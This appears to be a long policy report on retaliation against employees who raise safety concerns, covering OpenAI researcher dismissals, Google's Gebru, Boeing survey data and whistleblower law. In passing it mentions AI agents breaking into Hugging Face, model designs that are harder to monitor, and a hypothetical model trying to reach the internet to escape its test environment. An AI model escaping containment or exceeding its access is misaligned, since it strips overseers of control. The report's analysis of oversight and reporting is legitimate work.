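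| September | Wang, Korbak and Balesni posted on X about safety. |
| Not disclosed | OpenAI investigated the three. |
| Week of 28 September | OpenAI dismissed them. |
| 1 October | The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals. |
| 8 October | The three published their letter. |
| 9 October | OpenAI defended the dismissals on X. |
| 29 October | Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about them. |
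| 16 November | OpenAI announced its programme for outside assessors. |

According to a CNBC report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), some of the September posts called on labs to pace development and others raised other safety concerns. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety then called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

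OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company later described a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons. On 9 October, OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed. It added, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns" (quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). It also praised the three for being willing to speak up.

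### The accusations and the answers

OpenAI has described the alleged misconduct only in general terms, so the more specific accusations come mostly from the researchers' accounts of what managers told them, or from rumours the researchers wanted to deny.

Two of the accusations concern contact with outsiders. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no examples and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company accused him in his exit call of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied he had leaked its intellectual property. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes his denial: "I never shared company IP." OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

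The researchers answered that talking to outsiders was part of their jobs. They wrote that Balesni had checked with his managers throughout and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They said OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. OpenAI says the policies were clear. Both could be right, since a company can have a clear general rule against sharing internal documents without having decided what an employee may tell an auditor during an emergency. If so, Korbak and OpenAI might have honestly disagreed about whether a detail was safe to share.

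*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in encrypted Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood. A company that has let auditors in has good reason to want a record of what its staff tell them. But plenty of people who care about security use disappearing messages for everything, and Redwood was one of the organizations OpenAI had allowed to see its records. Once the messages are gone, it's hard for either side to show whether they contained secrets.

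Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for a different reason, accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She said she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

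This accusation is the easiest to check, because OpenAI should have records of Wang's first request to IT, the messages she opened, and her message to the executive. If she made the request before the sensitive email was sent, and opened only that email, her explanation is probably true and dismissal looks harsh. If she opened forty of the executive's messages over two months, an accident is much less likely. OpenAI has not published these records, possibly for privacy reasons.

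The researchers also denied a rumour that they were the source for The Information's article, which reported that OpenAI was using new and less monitorable designs. They said they didn't know who the source was and had no motive to leak, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. The argument is reasonable, but someone who feared that these designs were dangerous might also have wanted the public to know about them. Anyone looking for the source would naturally have started with people who worked on Astra's monitorability, so the three could have come under suspicion even if nobody at OpenAI resented their views. The company has not publicly accused them of this leak.

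Another rumour was that they had shared a "board-level memo". They said OpenAI had never raised this with them and that they believed the rumour was based on a mistake.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not said which policies the researchers broke, what information they mishandled, who received it, or when and why its investigation began. This makes it hard to judge Balesni's claim that the company's stated reason was a pretext to hide the real one. He invited OpenAI to write to the three of them with any specific concerns, so their own privacy is a weak reason for refusing to tell them. The company could have other reasons, such as avoiding a lawsuit or protecting the information it says they mishandled.

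Twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, asked OpenAI in their letter of 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and why the company thought this justified dismissal. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups. They gave the company until 13 November to answer.

In the same letter, the lawmakers cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. It is unclear whether either employee was among the three researchers. If one was, OpenAI dismissed someone whose warning had just proved correct, which would strengthen the claim that the dismissal was retaliation but wouldn't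 prove it.

No outside review of the dismissals, and no lawsuit by the researchers, seems to have become public by early December. OpenAI did change its rules on outside contact. In their letter, the three researchers had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, and had asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI did not drop METR. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organizations that would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

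The new arrangement is narrower than what Altman had promised. Apollo Research, another of the four, said that it may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). For example, if an unapproved tester wanted to tell Apollo that OpenAI's monitoring data left out the worst week of the year, OpenAI would know about the approach before Apollo heard the details. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

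Korbak called Altman's earlier pledge "an awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was happier with the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen credible assessors, but agreed that it didn't meet the pledge. The rule at least makes employees' position clear, which is part of what the three had asked for. But an employee who wants to warn an assessor without OpenAI knowing is worse off than if Altman had kept his promise.

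### Timnit Gebru at Google

Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several co-authors, some of them at universities, wrote a paper about the biases and environmental impact of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if the company would not meet her conditions. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticizing Google's record on diversity and its treatment of the paper.

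The next day, in early December, Google told Gebru that it was accepting her resignation immediately. It said that parts of her email to the group were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said Google had fired her. She had offered to leave under certain conditions but had not agreed to leave that day, so "fired" seems more accurate than "resigned".

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and that Gebru had submitted it for internal review only a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. Colleagues said Google did not normally enforce the two-week requirement. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of their literature reviews. If this was typical, Google had applied a stricter standard to a paper that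 criticized a technology the company was selling.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised a review. The company finished it in February 2021 and changed some procedures, but did not publish the findings. On the day it finished the review, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru, so she could have broken a security rule while trying to document an injustice.

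### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team. He said that in 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep spies, especially Chinese government spies, from stealing its models and research secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board. He said human resources gave him an official warning for this and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. thezvi collected these claims and found them alarming, but had only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

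OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information. It dismissed another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document of ideas about preparing for artificial general intelligence, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. He said this was normal at OpenAI then. He also said the company told him it was dismissing him, rather than giving him a warning, because of his security memo.

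OpenAI denied that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised led to his departure, and disputed his description of its security. If he quoted the company correctly, he would have had a strong argument under a contributing-factor test like the one for aviation workers, because the warning in his memo would have been part of the reason OpenAI dismissed him. But nobody has published a recording or letter that confirms his account of the conversation.

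A third possible explanation is that someone at OpenAI wanted Aschenbrenner out for supporting his ally Ilya Sutskever, which would have little to do with the document or Chinese spies. The dismissals followed a power struggle at the company in which Sutskever had helped to remove Altman. Before dismissing Aschenbrenner, OpenAI asked him about his team's loyalty to the company and what he had done during that struggle.

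Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni all said that OpenAI's researchers commonly shared ideas with outside safety experts, and that the company punished them for doing the same. After Aschenbrenner's dismissal, OpenAI had more than two years to explain to its staff exactly what they could share. If it did, publishing that explanation now would strengthen its case.

### Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI

Beiermeister was the OpenAI executive responsible for product policy, the rules on how people may use its products. She opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content for adults, and she raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, within weeks of these objections, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her concerns played no part. She denied discriminating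 against anyone.

Unlike the accusations against Korbak and Aschenbrenner, the accusation against Beiermeister has no obvious connection with her warning. An outsider who read Aschenbrenner's document could form a view on whether it contained secrets, but can't tell how Beiermeister treated a colleague. If the male employee complained months before she first objected to adult mode, retaliation would be a less likely explanation for the complaint, though not necessarily for the dismissal. If he complained a week after her objection, OpenAI would have more to explain. No date for either is public.

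### Comparing the four cases

| Case | What they raised, and with whom | Time until dismissal | Reason given | How the company treated others | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Korbak and Balesni, 2026 | Safety and pacing, in public; monitorability, with colleagues, executives and outsiders | Weeks after their September posts | Mishandling sensitive information | Unknown | None made public |
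| Gebru, 2020 | The handling of her paper and of diversity, with managers and an internal group | About a day after her email to the group | Her supposed resignation, and the email | Colleagues said Google enforced its review rules loosely for others | None made public; Google kept its own findings private |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Weak security, with colleagues and the board | Months after the memo | Leaking | It also dismissed Izmailov over alleged leaks | None made public |
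| Beiermeister, 2026 | Adult mode and child safety, inside the company | Weeks | Discrimination against a colleague | Unknown | None made public |

As with the parts inspector who missed morning briefings, the most revealing evidence is usually how the company treated other employees. Izmailov's dismissal is weak evidence in OpenAI's favor. If he had not criticized its security, the company was apparently willing to dismiss people over alleged leaks alone. But Izmailov had also spent time on the safety team, and there is no public evidence that he and Aschenbrenner did the same thing.

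Since 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter, calling for slower development can't have been enough, by itself, to get someone dismissed. But most of the signers probably never gave auditors technical details of a break-in, so the 2026 case would be better compared with those of other OpenAI staff who dealt with METR and Redwood that summer, including any who used disappearing messages and kept their jobs.

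Nobody independent has publicly checked the company's reason for the dismissal in any of the four cases. The FAA could investigate in the SPEEA case, but no US regulator has a similar role at OpenAI. OpenAI's safety committees, to which the three researchers addressed their letter, could ask to see the evidence. A report from them would be better than a press statement, but not fully independent.

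### Why timing isn't enough

A dismissal soon after a warning looks suspicious, and it often should. How suspicious depends partly on how often the employee gives warnings.

The timing of a dismissal is hardly any evidence of retaliation if the employee objects often. Suppose a payroll clerk complains about the company once in ten years and is out of a job within a week. There are about 520 weeks in ten years, so it would be quite a coincidence if the two events were unrelated. But a safety researcher, whose job is to find problems, might object to something every month. If the company dismisses that researcher, it will almost certainly do so within a month of an objection, whether the reason is the objection or the theft of laptops.

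The three OpenAI researchers are closer to the second example. The Hugging Face break-in gave safety staff more reason to speak out. It also required some of them to talk to outside investigators, which gave them more opportunities to break rules about information. Warnings and rule-breaking would therefore probably both have increased in the same few weeks, even if OpenAI never punished anybody for a warning.

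The order of events inside the company would be more informative. If OpenAI opened its investigation on 20 August, posts from September can't have caused it, although managers might still have treated the researchers more harshly because of them. If OpenAI started searching their phones the morning after a critical post, the timing would be strong evidence against the company.

Gebru's case depends much less on timing, because Google cited her email to colleagues. The question is whether that email was a legitimate reason to end her employment immediately. A company can reasonably expect its managers not to undermine it in front of staff. But if managers can complain only in private to the people they are complaining about, those people can easily ignore them.

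### How a confidentiality rule can become a pretext

AI labs have good reasons to control information. A rival could save months of work by learning how a model's design differs from its predecessor's. Criminals might be able to use unpublished details of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even a well-meaning researcher can misjudge what is harmless, and the company can't take back a secret once it has reached the wrong person. Aschenbrenner himself had warned that OpenAI didn't protect its secrets well enough, so he could hardly object to strict rules in general.

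Strict rules are easy to break, which lets an employer choose which violators to punish. Suppose a lab requires written permission before anyone sends an internal document to an outsider. Forty employees work with outside evaluators, and over one summer 30 of them send something without permission, usually because an auditor needs it that afternoon. Managers ignore this until three of the 30 publicly criticize the company. They then search those three employees' phones, find the violations and dismiss all three.

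The stated reason would be true in this example, since all three broke the rule. It would also be a pretext, because the lab would have let them continue breaking it if they had kept their criticism to themselves. In an honest investigation, the lab might have read all 40 employees' messages, warned the 25 who sent harmless schedules, and dismissed the five who sent unreleased design documents. If three of those five happened to be critics, newspapers might report the honest dismissals and the pretextual ones in almost the same words.

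Neither proof that Korbak or Balesni broke a rule nor proof that OpenAI disliked their views would establish why OpenAI dismissed them.

### The effect on colleagues

Like the missed promotion in Morrison and Milliken's example, a dismissal can frighten colleagues whatever the reason for it. For example, an OpenAI researcher who sees a model behave strangely in a test might wonder whether METR has seen something similar. In August the researcher might have phoned METR to ask. In October, after three colleagues lost their jobs over unspecified contact with outsiders, he or she might wait a week for the legal department's permission, or decide that the question isn't important enough.

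OpenAI wants its staff to think twice before sharing a model's design, and deterring dangerous leaks is useful. But employees can't limit their caution to real violations if they don't know what the violation was. Wang wrote that the message to her former colleagues was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". She has an interest in putting it that way, but OpenAI's explanation is so vague that her former colleagues can't easily rule it out.

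There is little evidence of how many people at OpenAI have become more cautious. The three researchers said that their former colleagues were afraid to speak, and they probably heard this from friends who still worked there. But they were also trying to win an argument with the company, and frightened employees are more likely to contact them than others are. In an internal memo that it gave to NPR, OpenAI assured staff that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. An employee who already trusts the company will probably believe that, but one who doesn't would want to know what Korbak told METR that he shouldn't have.

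OpenAI could help with this by explaining what kind of information was involved, as Joshua Achiam suggested, without revealing any secrets. It could say, for example, that one of the three had sent an outsider a diagram of an unreleased model. Researchers would then know that they could still phone METR about a strange test result.

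## What surveys and outside reviews measured

The cases at OpenAI and Boeing can't show how many employees keep quiet out of fear. Finding out would require questioning a large share of the staff and persuading frightened people to answer honestly. Boeing has asked its authorized representatives such questions since at least 2016, and a panel of outside experts interviewed Boeing employees in 2023. Nobody seems to have published anything comparable about an AI lab. Outsiders have mostly rated the labs' written promises instead.

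### Boeing's 2016 survey

In November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed the employees who did certification work for the agency. More than 520 took part. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee's staff reported that 39 percent of the authorized representatives who responded believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80 percent of those had experienced it more than once. In their comments, employees blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of being both the FAA's representative and Boeing's technical expert.

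According to the transcript of an October 2019 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, 29 percent agreed with another statement on the survey, "I am concerned about consequences if I report potential undue pressure." Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, answered that more than 90 percent were comfortable raising issues and about 97 percent understood how to do it. He also said that Boeing had commissioned the survey on its own initiative, shared the results with the FAA and acted on them.

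Muilenburg's figures are consistent with the 29 percent. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19 percent said both that they were comfortable raising issues and that they feared the consequences of reporting pressure. An engineer might readily tell colleagues that a wire runs too close to a fuel line, but hesitate to report the manager who said to leave it there.

The committee's staff did not say how many people Boeing had invited. Boeing had about 1,500 authorized representatives during the MAX's development, so if it asked all of them, only about a third replied. If everyone who replied was a representative, about 200 representatives reported undue pressure, which is more than one in eight of the whole group even if nobody else experienced any. The true share could have been much higher or lower than 39 percent, because people with a grievance may be either more eager or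 more afraid to fill in a survey. The percentages also don't show how many of the respondents worked on the MAX.

### Did the pressure ease?

Boeing repeated the survey in 2019, after the crashes, and the results were worse. The Spokesman-Review reported that 44 percent of the engineers described undue pressure and 37 percent worried about retaliation. In 2022, 49 percent said managers' interference had eased, 45 percent saw no change and 6 percent thought it had worsened. Broderick's *Survey Flags Concerns Within Boeing's FAA Designees*, which apparently describes the same survey, reported that nearly a quarter still feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns.

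An outside company now runs the survey for Boeing, under FAA oversight. Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) gives the results for 2022 to 2024. In the table, a dash marks a figure missing from these published accounts.

| Year | Reported pressure or interference | Feared consequences or retaliation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 39% | 29% | More than 520 people |
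| 2019 | 44% | 37% | 60% |
| 2022 | 13.9%, in the past 12 months | Nearly 25% | – |
| 2023 | 12.1%, in the past 12 months | – | – |
| 2024 | 8.9%, in the past 12 months | – | 67% of more than 900 |
| 2025 | "Statistically significant improvement" since 2022 | – | 62% of more than 900 |

The steep drop between 2019 and 2022 may be partly due to the wording. The later surveys ask only about the past 12 months, while accounts of the earlier ones mention no such limit. An engineer whose manager pressured them only in 2017 might have answered yes in 2019 and no in 2022.

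The fall from 13.9 to 8.9 percent is more convincing because Boeing asked the same question each year. In 2024, roughly 600 people responded, and about 54 of them reported interference. If the 300 who didn't respond were twice as likely to have experienced it as those who did, the share for the whole group would be about 12 percent. But the 67 percent response rate is high. Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor, told Aviation Week (*Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*) that 30 to 40 percent is typical for such surveys.

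Boeing published no percentage for 2025. Its statement that interference had fallen significantly since 2022 could be true even if the share had risen slightly since 2024. Alongside these results, Boeing also hasn't published a recent figure on how many employees fear retaliation, although that is a better measure of whether people would report the next problem.

The survey results were already improving when, according to the FAA, a Boeing employee pressed an ODA unit member to approve a 737 MAX. This was one of the alleged violations behind the fine the FAA proposed in 2025.

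### The expert panel of 2024

Congress ordered a broader review in the safety law it passed after the MAX crashes. Experts were to judge Boeing's safety culture and its fitness to do the FAA's work, but not to investigate particular accidents. The FAA chose the panel, which first met in March 2023 and reported in February 2024. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, the experts read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. They also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with FAA staff and Boeing employees, from line workers to a board member.

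The panel looked closely at Speak Up, the online reporting system Boeing launched in 2019. Employees didn't trust its promise of anonymity. They were unsure which of the company's several reporting systems to use, and those who submitted a report did not always hear what came of it. Most preferred to tell their manager. The panel could not confirm that managers systematically recorded and resolved these concerns. If a mechanic mentions a cracked bracket and the manager has it replaced, nobody may think to check the other aircraft with brackets from the same batch.

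The panel learned that managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also be responsible for investigating safety reports, including reports about their own part of the company. Some employees said this made them hesitate to report concerns.

In 2021, Boeing moved management of the ODA unit away from the design engineers and business units to try to protect its authorized representatives. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the ranking that determined whom the company would furlough first. Some representatives said that their leaders had started treating them differently or had changed their assignments without their asking. Some engineers still answered in practice to their old supervisors. Company supervisors also took part in the yearly audit of how engineers did their FAA work.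 The two engineers in the SPEEA case, who got poor reviews in 2023, complained about managers having much the same power.

The panel also calculated that product safety counted for about 4 percent of executives' annual bonuses for 2022. It said that in practice Boeing had focused on the "Speak" part of its slogan, "Seek, Speak & Listen", and had given little or no attention to the other two.

Interviews with so many people are better evidence of a general problem than the accounts of a few whistleblowers, who may have had unusually bad managers. But the panel did not publish the share of interviewees who feared retaliation, so "some" could mean eight people or eighty. Boeing arranged the logistics, and some employees said its lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The experts had signed confidentiality agreements, so outsiders can't check the company documents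 they relied on.

The experts thought it was up to Boeing to demonstrate its commitment to safety. When they asked for data on whether its reforms of the ODA unit were working, Boeing gave them none. They concluded that Boeing wasn't monitoring the results, which is a reasonable inference but doesn't mean the reforms had failed.

### What Boeing changed

The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. The FAA accepted all of them in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) and said it was tracking each one. By the following year, Boeing said every action it had planned in response was complete or substantially underway.

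Boeing says it no longer assigns a Speak Up report to the direct manager of the person who made it. It has trained the staff who handle reports, and employees can track their reports online. Authorized representatives now answer to engineering leaders with certification experience. They can also take concerns to an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser whose post Boeing created in 2022.

These changes address several of the panel's criticisms, though perhaps not fully. The panel had worried about managers investigating anyone in their own chain of command, and a rule that excludes the direct manager might still let that manager's boss investigate. Boeing says a third party evaluates each report but doesn't explain how far removed that person must be. Outside supervision was also incomplete in 2024, when an FAA manager told a hearing that the agency could see only some Speak Up reports, according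 to Air Freight News.

Boeing has also surveyed its whole workforce. In results from early 2025, only 42 percent had confidence in their senior leaders, and employees said it was difficult to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, Airways reported. Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) reported that by November 2025, the share who were proud to work at Boeing had risen from 67 to 79 percent, and answers to every question from the first survey had improved. The company gave no figure for fear of retaliation, and the pride figure doesn't measure it, since a machinist can be proud of building airliners and still be afraid of a supervisor.

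### Why more reports can be good or bad news

Employees made 220 percent more reports through Speak Up in 2024 than in 2023, or 3.2 times as many. Boeing says the number had "nearly quadrupled" by 2025, and takes this as a sign of growing trust. If both figures are right, reports grew by less than 25 percent in 2025, so most of the increase came in 2024.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off a 737 MAX in flight. Boeing then gave nearly 160,000 employees safety training that included how to report hazards. That May, AirInsight's *The Daily Boeing* (2024) asked whether the rise in concerns reflected a better culture or increased worry after the accident.

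The number of reports depends on how many problems employees notice and what share of them they report. Suppose a factory's workers notice 1,000 problems in a year and report 200, then file 640 reports the next year, the same percentage increase as Boeing's. They may have noticed 1,000 problems again and reported 64 percent of them, which would suggest much more trust. Or they may have noticed 3,200 problems and still reported only 20 percent.

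The increase in Boeing's Speak Up reports could also have come from employees using the system for concerns they used to tell their managers. That would give the company better records even if employees were no less afraid to raise concerns.

Boeing could separate these explanations by comparing the reports with problems found in other ways. If surprise inspections found about as many defects as before while reports tripled, employees were probably reporting a larger share of the defects. Boeing could also check whether employees had become more willing to give their names and whether more of the reports criticized managers, since reporting a supervisor for hiding a defect takes more courage than reporting the defect itself.

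Figures from the company's ethics office are also hard to interpret. Boeing (2026) counted 4,624 requests for an investigation in the year to October 2025, of which 3,324 contained enough information to investigate. It substantiated 42 percent, but it is unclear whether that means 42 percent of all requests (about 1,900) or of those with enough information (about 1,400). The requests concern misconduct in general, not just safety. More than a quarter lacked enough information to investigate, which may be partly because investigators can't easily ask people who report anonymously for missing details, such as a serial number.

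### Silence and punishment in other workplaces

Even a good survey about retaliation would miss many people who keep quiet. In 2003 interviews, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin asked 40 employees which issues they had not raised and why. The most common issues were doubts about the competence of a colleague or boss (37.5 percent) and problems with how the organization worked (35 percent). About 20 percent had kept quiet about an ethical problem or unfair treatment.

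The most common reason people gave for staying silent, at about 30 percent, was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Of the same group, 27.5 percent didn't want to damage a relationship, 25 percent thought speaking up would do no good, and 22.5 percent, or nine people, mentioned punishment. People could give several reasons, and the sample was too small for the order to mean much. Still, a survey that asks only about fear of retaliation would miss engineers who stay silent because nobody fixed earlier problems.

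In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had exposed each of 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said the company had fired them, made them quit under duress or significantly changed their responsibilities.

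The 82 percent figure is based on a few dozen people at most, because employees exposed only about a sixth of the frauds, and it records what they alleged. It isn't the chance that an employee who reports a problem will suffer for it, because the study leaves out warnings that companies dealt with quietly. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing, managers quietly fix 950 of the problems, and the other 50 cases reach the newspapers. If 41 of those 50 employees lose their jobs, the rate among the public cases is 82 percent, but the rate among everyone who reported something would be about 4 percent if none of the other 950 were punished.

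Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The industries differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that many people elsewhere know about wrongdoing and decide that reporting it would harm them too much. An AI researcher who warns about a danger rather than a fraud can rarely expect a reward.

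### Asking people who work at AI labs

No AI lab seems to have published a survey of whether its staff fear retaliation. An outside group such as AIWI can survey lab employees, but it has no staff lists from which to draw a random sample, so it has to rely on people who hear about the survey and choose to answer.

When employees choose whether to answer a survey, the result can be too high or too low. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees and 200 of them, or 10 percent, are afraid to raise concerns. If a fifth of the frightened employees answer and only 4 percent of the others do, 40 of the 112 replies come from frightened employees, and fear appears to affect 36 percent of the staff. But frightened employees might suspect that the lab could trace their answers. If only two of them reply, and the others still answer at the same rate, the figure falls to 3 percent. Collecting more replies in the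 same way wouldn't solve the problem.

### How raters score the labs

Outside raters mostly assess a lab's documents because they can't question its staff. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by the nonprofit SaferAI in December 2025, scores the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria, such as whether the company says how much risk it will accept and who can challenge a decision. One criterion is whether the company has a strong speak-up culture. Total scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent.

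A simplified example shows how little that criterion can affect the total. Suppose all 65 criteria count equally and a lab scores 35 percent, with nothing for speaking up. If the lab then adds a paragraph to its policy promising an anonymous hotline and no retaliation, and the raters give it full marks, its total rises by about 1.5 points, to 36.5 percent. The score will be the same even if nobody at the lab trusts the hotline. Another lab may get nothing for speaking up, even though its engineers argue openly with its executives every week, if its policy doesn't mention such arguments.

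The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses a broader range of evidence. The institute gathers public information and sends companies a questionnaire, and independent experts then grade the companies in six areas, including governance and accountability, which covers whistleblowing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. Because that grade combines all six areas, it doesn't show whether a lab's employees feel safe raising concerns. The questionnaire is little help on this point because the company fills it in.

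In its July 2025 edition, the institute noted that, of the companies it assessed, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI deserved credit for that, because outsiders can't judge a policy or find its gaps unless they can read it. But published text can mislead. In April 2024, a rater could have given OpenAI credit for its new anonymous hotline while the company was secretly asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it.

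These ratings are useful for comparing what companies have promised. Boeing would probably have scored well by the same method in 2023, since it had an anonymous reporting channel, an ombudsperson and more than 100 relevant policies and procedures. The expert panel had to interview employees to learn that many distrusted the channel or didn't know when to use it.

### How to measure fear at an AI lab

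To draw a fair sample, a reviewer would need the lab's full staff list and the freedom to choose whom to approach. The assessors now working inside OpenAI couldn't do this, because they are allowed to talk freely only to employees the company has approved. The lab would also have to release people from their confidentiality agreements for the review and keep its lawyers from briefing them.

Surveys should ask what people have done as well as how they feel. People may answer yes to "Do you feel comfortable raising concerns?" just to be polite. A better question is "In the past 12 months, did you decide not to report a safety problem?", followed by why. The reviewer should publish the exact wording, the number of people invited and the number who replied, and repeat the same questions every year.

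Anonymity is difficult in a small team. If a lab has nine people testing models for biological risks and the reviewer reports that one of them fears the team's manager, the manager may guess who it is. Survey researchers address this with a method called randomized response. Each person is asked whether they fear their manager and privately flips a coin. Those who get heads say yes regardless, and those who get tails answer honestly. A yes doesn't show that the person is afraid, but the reviewer can still estimate how many people are. If 60 percent say yes, about 50 percent did so because of the coin. The other 10 percent came from the half who answered honestly, so about 20 percent of the staff are afraid. The coin flips make this estimate less precise. With 400 replies, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent, and for a team of nine the method would be useless.

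A survey can measure employees' fear of retaliation but not whether that fear is justified. A reviewer would need personnel records to determine that. Suppose 15 of 60 employees who objected to a launch got poor ratings at their next review, compared with six of 60 colleagues who had similar jobs and earlier ratings but didn't object. The lab would need to explain the difference, though the reviewer should still check whether the objectors' work had changed.

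The reviewer should also find the people who have left. If 30 of a lab's 100 safety researchers are afraid to speak and 20 of those 30 resign, the next survey will show that the share who are afraid has fallen from 30 percent to 12.5 percent (10 of 80), even if managers treat no one better.

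## What the law and company policies protect

Whether the law would help an employee who fears retaliation depends on what they believed, whom they told, whether the law covers their job, and what a court could award.

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tests new models for a frontier AI lab. One model keeps looking for a way to reach the internet from its closed test environment, and the researcher comes to believe it may get out. The lab has broken no law. The researcher tells a manager, then a regulator, then an outside evaluator who is studying the same model, and finally a journalist. The lab fires the researcher. Whether the firing was illegal could depend on which of these conversations prompted it.

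### Aviation

A Boeing engineer with a similar worry would rely on AIR21, which protects reports to the company or the federal government about suspected violations of aviation safety rules. It does not separately protect reports of dangers that break no rule, but the FAA has so many rules that this gap is less important. For example, its certification standards require that a failure that would prevent an airliner from landing safely be extremely improbable. An engineer who thinks one bad sensor could bring down a plane can therefore report a suspected violation, while the AI researcher has no similar rule to cite.

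In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which extended AIR21 to manufacturers. The act also made it illegal for a supervisor at a maker of large airliners to interfere with an authorized representative's work for the FAA, for example by threatening the representative or assigning conflicting duties. A supervisor who does this can personally face a civil penalty. Under the act, companies also cannot forbid representatives to talk directly to FAA staff.

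The FAA followed this with new policies in 2022. Gates reported that the policies require Boeing to watch for interference, investigate every allegation and send the results to the agency. A representative can use these rules without having lost a job or a pay rise, because the pressure itself is the offence, whereas AIR21 applies only after the employer has penalised someone.

### California's SB 53

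California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main US law written for people who warn about frontier AI. Its whistleblower section covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher in the example tests models and so probably qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the lab's servers and notices the same behaviour probably doesn't. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted.

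To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lists a model's escape from its developer's control as one kind of incident, but the escape must still be capable of causing harm on that scale. SB 53 doesn't protect a researcher for warning that a model will break into one company and cause $40 million in damage. It probably wouldn't have protected someone who predicted July's break-in at Hugging Face and nothing worse, either.

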